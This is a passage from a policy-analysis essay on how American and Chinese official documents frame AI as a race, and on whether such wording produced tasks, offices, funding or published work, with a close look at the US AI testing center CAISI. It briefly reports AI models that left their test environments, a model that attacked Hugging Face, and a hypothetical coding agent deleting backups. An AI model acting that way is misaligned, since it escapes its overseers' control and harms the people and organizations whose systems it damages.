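The American column fits the later documents well. For instance, four of the five sentences on AI in the 2025 National Security Strategy are about staying ahead. The Chinese column may be incomplete because Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues used publicly accessible documents, and a government may leave its military plans out of those.

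They also concluded that governments want to lead in AI for the status as well as the practical benefits. If so, some of the language about an AI race comes more from national pride than from fear, and better intelligence about Chinese weapons would not end it.

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the AI arms race"), reached similar conclusions from 34 strategy papers. They proposed replacing "arms race" with "geopolitical innovation race", for four reasons:

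- Governments sometimes describe AI as a contest with one winner and sometimes as a field in which several countries can gain.
- They present themselves as coordinating networks of companies and universities, whereas an arms race is between states.
- They want wealth and status as well as security.
- They rarely describe AI as a weapon, and more often as a technology with broad uses.

This correction is useful because an arms-control treaty designed for missiles would suit a general technology badly. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a short account of the same research by the researchers' group at Darmstadt, PEASEC, adds that countries have opportunities to cooperate but governments rarely use them. Daniel Lambach worked on both this study and the one with 81 documents, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

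Guo and Zhang used software to study official EU, Chinese and American texts from 2023 to 2025. The program scored how often pairs of words appeared within 15 words of each other, from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always together). In the EU texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" was "health", at 0.52. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability", at 0.24. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use the same word for different things, and that the Americans mean a well-engineered system.

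That conclusion fits the later emphasis on reliable and robust systems in NSPM-11, but the evidence for the American part is very weak. Guo and Zhang list "robustness" and "reliability" in exactly 15 windows each in the American texts. The windows are 15 words long and overlap, so a word that appears once falls inside 15 of them. Each word therefore seems to appear only once, perhaps in the same sentence. The scores imply that the American texts total only about 2,000 words after cleaning, far fewer than Biden's Executive Order 14110 alone, which Guo and Zhang list as part of the collection. Some of the text was probably lost in processing. The evidence for the EU result is much stronger, since "health" appears in 975 windows.

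*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) comes closest to comparing how governments describe hazards. Its researchers read more than 40 American and Chinese government and company documents in the original languages. They included risks that don't require an adversary, such as poor reliability, and found areas where the two countries' concerns overlapped.

The studies divide as follows by the kind of text they used:

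| Study | Kind of text | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Press | Over 4,000 articles | Labeling of frames |
| Imbrie and colleagues | Press, including press releases | 125,567 articles on AI | Keyword search |
| McInerney | Press | Selected articles | Close reading |
| Stone | Speech and writing by many groups | 300,000 words | Analysis of metaphors |
| Bareis and Katzenbach | Official | 14 documents | Close reading |
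| Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues | Official | 81 documents | Analysis of narratives |
| Schmid and colleagues | Official | 34 documents | Analysis under four themes |
| Guo and Zhang | Official | About 2,000 words for the US, by inference | Word associations |
| *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* | Official and corporate | Over 40 documents | Comparison of risks and policies |

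### The case that race language raises the risk

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against describing AI development as a race in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race can discourage cooperation and open debate even if nobody is racing. They also warned that if the talk starts a real race, developers may neglect safety to stay ahead, and that if somebody wins, the winner may have a dangerous amount of power.

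The "Speed Wins" passage in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum is the clearest official example of the second stage. It combines race language with lower caution, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, because a secretary who already wanted faster adoption would naturally describe adoption as a race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He called the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger forms of the story come almost entirely from the West. He argued that the real race to build AI as capable as people is among mostly American companies. He added that many prominent people who promote the story benefit from it through investment or looser rules.

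*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains how domestic politics could cause the harm. Once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a "nearly irresistible argument" against regulation, since anyone who proposes a safety rule seems to be helping China. The AI Action Plan's proposals to cut regulation give this some support. Critics at the Stimson Center, a think tank, objected in *Beyond the Space Race* that the plan treated innovation as zero-sum.

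Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is about a narrower race, to build superintelligence in the original sense of AI that surpasses humans. They argue that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that saw the United States about to get it would have a strong motive to attack first. They also argue that a racing government would be more likely to lose control of the system, and that if it succeeded, a few officials would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

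They conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. An invented example shows why words could matter in that situation. The numbers are how good each outcome is for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

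Suppose American officials think there is a 75 percent chance that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average, and racing is worth (0.75 × 3) + (0.25 × 2) = 2.75, so they hold back. If speeches about China's determination to win reduce their estimate to 50 percent, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so they race. Holding back is worth more only when their estimate is above two-thirds. Chinese officials who read the same speeches may make the same calculation about the United States.

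The argument depends on the 3 in the bottom row. Someone who thinks that building superintelligence alone would be the best outcome would put a 5 there. Racing is then better whatever China does, so the situation is a *prisoner's dilemma* and speeches don't affect the choice. The disagreement is therefore about whether a lone winner could control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman also want verification and controls on computing power, because relying on promises alone would be foolish even in a trust dilemma.

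### The case that the rivalry is real

The most direct defense of officials' talk about competition is that the competition is real. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, criticizes the race idea and argues that most countries don't need to build the best models, but it still calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China.

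Many scholars of international relations would expect US officials to compete with China over AI whatever language they used. Yujia He and Richard Heeks describe the neorealist view that competition follows when a rising state approaches the strength of the leading one. Cecilia Ducci and Pak K. Lee disagree, arguing that changes in the dominant American narratives shaped the US side of the technology war. Their argument has some force because China grew gradually, while US policy turned from engagement to confrontation fairly quickly. But a shift in power could also explain that turn, since a government can take years to notice a gradual change and then react all at once.

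The Chinese documents are the best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the AI race is a fiction. China's official narrative centers on becoming an AI superpower by 2030, according to Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues, and US intelligence agencies cite the same date. The claim holds up better for a race for superintelligence and world domination, since Chinese officials write more about the economy, though public documents can't show what they plan in secret.

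The reply is a good defense of officials' honesty, but it does not address the worry about safety. Airlines compete fiercely for passengers and still share information about accidents. Officials can accurately say that China wants to lead in AI and still tell China about a dangerous fault. The 2026 threat assessment contains both race language and a warning about AI autonomy.

Race language does most harm when it is vague about what the race is meant to achieve. Katzke and Futerman point out that the usual American aim, to keep a general lead in technology, doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Trump has since blurred the distinction between these aims by promising to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence", his official name for AI in general. An official in Beijing could reasonably read that promise as announcing the race that Katzke and Futerman warn against.

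### What the studies have not tested

Close reading can show that officials tell a certain story, but it gives little idea of how much of the text that story takes up. Even accurate quotations from the 2026 threat assessment can mislead. A researcher who quoted only its sentences about keeping humans in control could conclude that the intelligence agencies fear runaway machines, while another who quoted only its eight sentences about the AI race could conclude that they care only about China. Bareis and Katzenbach's collection presents a similar difficulty because it includes the 2018 defense strategy, which has two sentences on AI, alongside documents that are entirely about AI.

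It is also unclear whether a second reader would interpret the texts the same way. Imbrie and colleagues labeled 10,000 articles under written rules to develop their search, but their brief includes no measure of agreement between coders, and Bareis and Katzenbach describe no such check in their methods. Software avoids disagreement between people, but researchers still have to choose the keywords or the size of the window, and a different choice can change the result.

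A more serious problem is that these studies lack comparison documents. Governments write national AI strategies partly to announce that they intend to lead, so competitive language in them is unsurprising. To show that officials treat AI unusually, a researcher would need to count the same kind of language in documents about another technology. If half of official sentences about AI and half of those about quantum computing were about a race, the language would reflect how US officials write about technology in general.

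*Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) used ChatGPT to help analyze 714 documents from the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and found that the organizations' approaches to AI mostly complemented each other. The 145 NATO documents would make a good comparison with the Pentagon's, since both sets are about defense. CNTR Monitor, a German arms-control publication, has examined 19 national security strategies from 12 countries, which would help show whether the American ones are unusual.

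The largest gap in these studies is that they examine what speakers said and not what audiences believed, although the theory holds that securitization succeeds only when the audience accepts it. Companies' letters to the government offer only limited evidence of that acceptance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that before the AI Action Plan came out, Amazon told the White House that "economic and national security interests" were best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". Amazon may have been repeating what officials wanted to hear, or it may have been trying to persuade them, which would make Amazon the speaker and the White House the audience.

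Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they gave congressional staff one of two short briefings on the same AI model, one about China catching up and the other about the model's faults, and then asked whether the government should test the model before its release. If both groups gave about the same answers, critics of race language would have less to worry about.

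## How to judge whether the wording matters

The number of sentences about a hazard doesn't show whether officials neglected it. Agencies may be working on a danger that no strategy mentions, or presidents may mention one every year and do nothing about it. A better test of a sentence is whether it led to a task, an office, money and published work. The testing of American AI models has a task and an office, but little money and no current publications. The 2026 threat assessment's sentences on human control are harder to connect to any result.

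### Four steps from words to work

| Step | Question | Where to look | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Has somebody with authority told a named official to act on this hazard? | Laws, executive orders, memoranda | A recommendation |
| Office | Does a particular unit have the job, with staff and a head? | Appointments, staff lists | A single meeting |
| Money | Has Congress or an agency paid for the work? | Appropriations | A budget request |
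| Published work | Can outsiders read the results? | Test reports, standards | An announcement that work has begun |

The test should be applied to one hazard at a time. An office that checks whether AI models can help terrorists doesn't count as work on misalignment. It also helps to check whether the work began before the sentence appeared. Failing the last step is weaker evidence of neglect than failing any of the others, because the work may be secret. Passing all four steps shows that officials acted, but not that they made anyone safer.

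Trump's order to write "super intelligence" is a useful test of the method because it changed the term but not the legal definition. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department put the new term into emails, speeches, websites and job titles but kept its legal language. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies still write "AI". The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" and said that the mission and existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

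Nothing seems to have changed at the Pentagon on the first three steps, but the last is less certain. Experts have urged the renamed office to share more with the public, as its predecessor did, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

### The testing of American models

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and, in NSM-25, asked it to test for misuse and for autonomous malicious behavior by models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of duties. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behavior,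 but only in adversaries' systems. The list doesn't mention American models that evade control, although "such as" leaves room for them.

Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness, and wrote that "language is never neutral". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both are partly right, because the tests for misuse survived but the test for autonomous behavior is no longer explicitly included.

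The voluntary testing has since grown. In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) exists but has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs its parent institute, then became acting director of the center as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

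The center still had no permanent head in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The center's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

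Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money. One way to tell who is right is to see whether the center ever publishes a finding that embarrasses a large American developer.

Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the center's real budget nearer $15 million because it also had a loan from a federal technology fund. The institute also estimated the cost of doing everything the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked of the center.

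| | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | 10 |
| Fiscal 2026, including the loan | 15 |
| House bill to establish the center in law | 20 |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| British counterpart, from the AP's comparison | About 80 |
| IFP's estimate for every task | Up to 84 |

Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, thinks the center needs close to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because he couldn't yet say exactly what the center would require.

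IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

The size of the budget affects which hazards the center can study. IFP expects that with $26 million, the center would run core tests for weapons, hacking and Chinese backdoors, but would not join DARPA's research on interpretability and control. The White House's request would therefore mostly fund tests for misuse.

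**Published work.** In June 2026 officials told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). Both evaluations he cited were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The AP reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

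The center's funding history is the best evidence on whether the wording mattered. Its appropriation stayed at $10 million while Lutnick changed its name and duties, and the Action Plan then gave it more to do. The new wording changed what the center looks for but had no visible effect on its funding. The larger request for 2027 may be the first sign of such an effect.

### The 2026 assessment's sentences on human control

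ODNI wrote in its March 2026 assessment that humans must keep control of "the machines" and that careful engineering must reduce the risk of AI autonomy. ODNI can't give orders through an assessment, so whether this wording matters depends on whether someone else later assigned a matching task.

The nearest match is NSPM-11, which Trump signed eleven weeks later and which includes requirements for controllable AI and standard testing methods. Another possible match is the Super Intelligence Force's demand that companies report rogue behavior.

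The timing alone doesn't show that the assessment led to either task. Trump had other reasons for NSPM-11, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the companies' own disclosures are a more likely cause of the Force's demand. The Action Plan had already recommended research on control, and an assurance standard from the DNI, eight months before the assessment came out, so ODNI may simply have been repeating existing policy. To show that the assessment's sentences had an effect, a researcher would need evidence such as an order that cites them, a committee that asked for a follow-up, or an official who remembers acting on them.

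ODNI didn't name an office to keep humans in control, and it couldn't have funded one. Outsiders would struggle to find any such funding, because the government publishes little more than its total intelligence spending.

Events at ODNI show why an assigned task matters more than a sentence in an assessment. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reported in June 2026 that these staff had no tasks or outdated ones, according to a source. There is no sign that any of them worked on AI, but an analyst whose only mandate was a line in an old assessment would be easy to send back to their home agency.

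If the next assessment, due in February 2027, discusses the models that left their test environments or specifies whose machines it means, the 2026 sentences will look like the start of further work on the subject. If it only repeats that human control is "essential", they will look more like stock language.

### The view that the documents leave a dangerous gap

IFP provides the best evidence for this view, although its argument is more about capacity than wording. It describes the government's reaction when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that could carry out large cyberattacks. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to Anthropic's model.

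The documents do cover hacking. If agencies were unready for it, they are probably less ready for a model that misbehaves on its own, which the documents mostly leave out. The incidents of mid-2026 make this a practical concern. After OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, Obernolte called it a "loss of control" and said that it made CAISI's mission more urgent. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also argues that frontier AI exposes the limits of American testing and governance.

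Some support comes from the president's own side. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, for the America First Policy Institute, rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism" but warns that the potential for "large-scale malfunction" grows as companies deploy more capable agents. He wants named agencies to run independent tests of frontier models. However, his emergency plans cover only cyberattacks and bioweapons, not the malfunctions he warns about.

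The IFP example also weakens the case for better wording, because officials had written about AI and hacking for years and were still unprepared. Writing more about misalignment might achieve just as little without funding.

The case that the wording matters would be weaker if agencies addressed AI risks without a strategy requiring it. For example, CAISI's unpublished tests might already look for models that break rules unprompted. The case would also be weaker if agencies had responded to malfunctions as well as they respond to attacks.

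### The view that adversaries are the proper subject

Few people defend this view in full. Lutnick comes closest on testing, since most of the risks he lists require a malicious user. Mahmood comes closest on strategy, since most of his proposals are about denying AI to adversaries and preparing for their attacks, but he is an imperfect example because he also worries about malfunction. ODNI relied on a similar view in 2025 when it organized the threat assessment by perpetrator.

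The best argument for leaving AI accidents out of these documents is that other parts of government can handle them. The AP compares AI testing with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The National Security Strategy leaves out car crashes, and nobody concludes from this that the country neglects them. Intelligence officers would add little to the crash data, and a threat assessment that listed every domestic accident would be too long to be useful.

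This is a good argument for short threat assessments, but it holds only if another body handles AI accidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American models under voluntary agreements, cannot impose a standard, and has stopped publishing.

Congress hasn't filled the role either. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, but a letter from members of Congress can't compel an answer. His office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says both companies gave some information but neither was as open as the members had demanded.

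The clearest evidence against this view would be a serious accident whose records no civilian agency could obtain. The exchange with Casar is a mild version of that. The case for this view would be much stronger if Congress gave CAISI enough money, a duty to publish and the power to demand incident reports.

### The view that security documents bring secrecy and haste

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, each make part of this argument. Both criticize current policy, but their criticisms suggest what could happen if officials treated faults in American models as a security matter too.

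Protect Democracy sued federal agencies because they had revealed very little about the new framework for testing AI models, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The administration had finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The two sides then reached an agreement. The White House cyber office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

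The Brennan Center (2026) gives the June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an example of haste. It called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might preview how the administration will regulate AI. Scholars of securitization warn about this kind of exceptional measure.

Secrecy often makes sense when the danger is an attacker, but less so when it is an accident. If testers found that a popular coding agent sometimes deleted backups, every company using it would need to know. The pause in CAISI's reports came about a week after Trump gave the NSA the leading role in deciding which models to cover, and it shows how easily this kind of disclosure can be interrupted.

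But this is a stronger argument against giving the work to security agencies than against mentioning the hazard. ODNI published its sentences on human control in an unclassified report, and including them didn't cause anything to be classified. Budd supported the NSA's role and also asked that CAISI continue to publish, so the choice isn't all or nothing.

This view would be weaker if security agencies released useful findings about faults in American models. NSPM-11 gives agencies an opportunity to be more open, since they may publish its standard testing methods "where appropriate". The view would also be weaker if civilian testers were just as secretive, for instance because developers insisted on protecting trade secrets, since the security label would then not be the main cause of the secrecy.

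### How readings go wrong

Four mistakes are common when people read these documents for evidence of what the government thinks or does.

An official who leaves out a hazard may think it unimportant, but may also have run out of space or consider it someone else's job. Lutnick's list for CAISI doesn't mention loss of control, but the list contains no claim that models can't escape control and no ban on testing for it. It is stronger evidence of dismissal if an official explicitly denies the hazard, removes it from a draft, or cuts a related task that an earlier document included.

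NSPM-11 has a classified annex, so its public text can't show that Trump gave no orders about a particular hazard. But it is also a mistake to assume that the annex contains whatever seems to be missing, because that makes any claim of neglect impossible to prove. Secret work often leaves public traces, such as job advertisements, contracts or testimony to Congress. If none appear after several years, it is reasonable to doubt that much is happening.

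**The word "reliability" doesn't necessarily show concern about misalignment.** The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft that is probably an early text of Obernolte's bill, has a section headed "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability". That heading could cover anything from software that crashes to a model that deceives its operators, and a model can also pursue the wrong aim reliably. But DARPA put its discussion of misalignment under a heading about reliable performance, so a reader can't dismiss the word and has to judge by the definitions and tasks under the heading.

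One line of text is not enough to show that a policy exists. Giella reports that on December 4, 2026, Trump said of AI that "sometimes it might be too super", and added, "We have to be a little bit careful with that". The remark reasonably belongs in a collection of warnings about AI, but it assigned no tasks, created no office and provided no money. A policy can also take effect without any text announcing it, as the restriction on Claude Fable 5 did.
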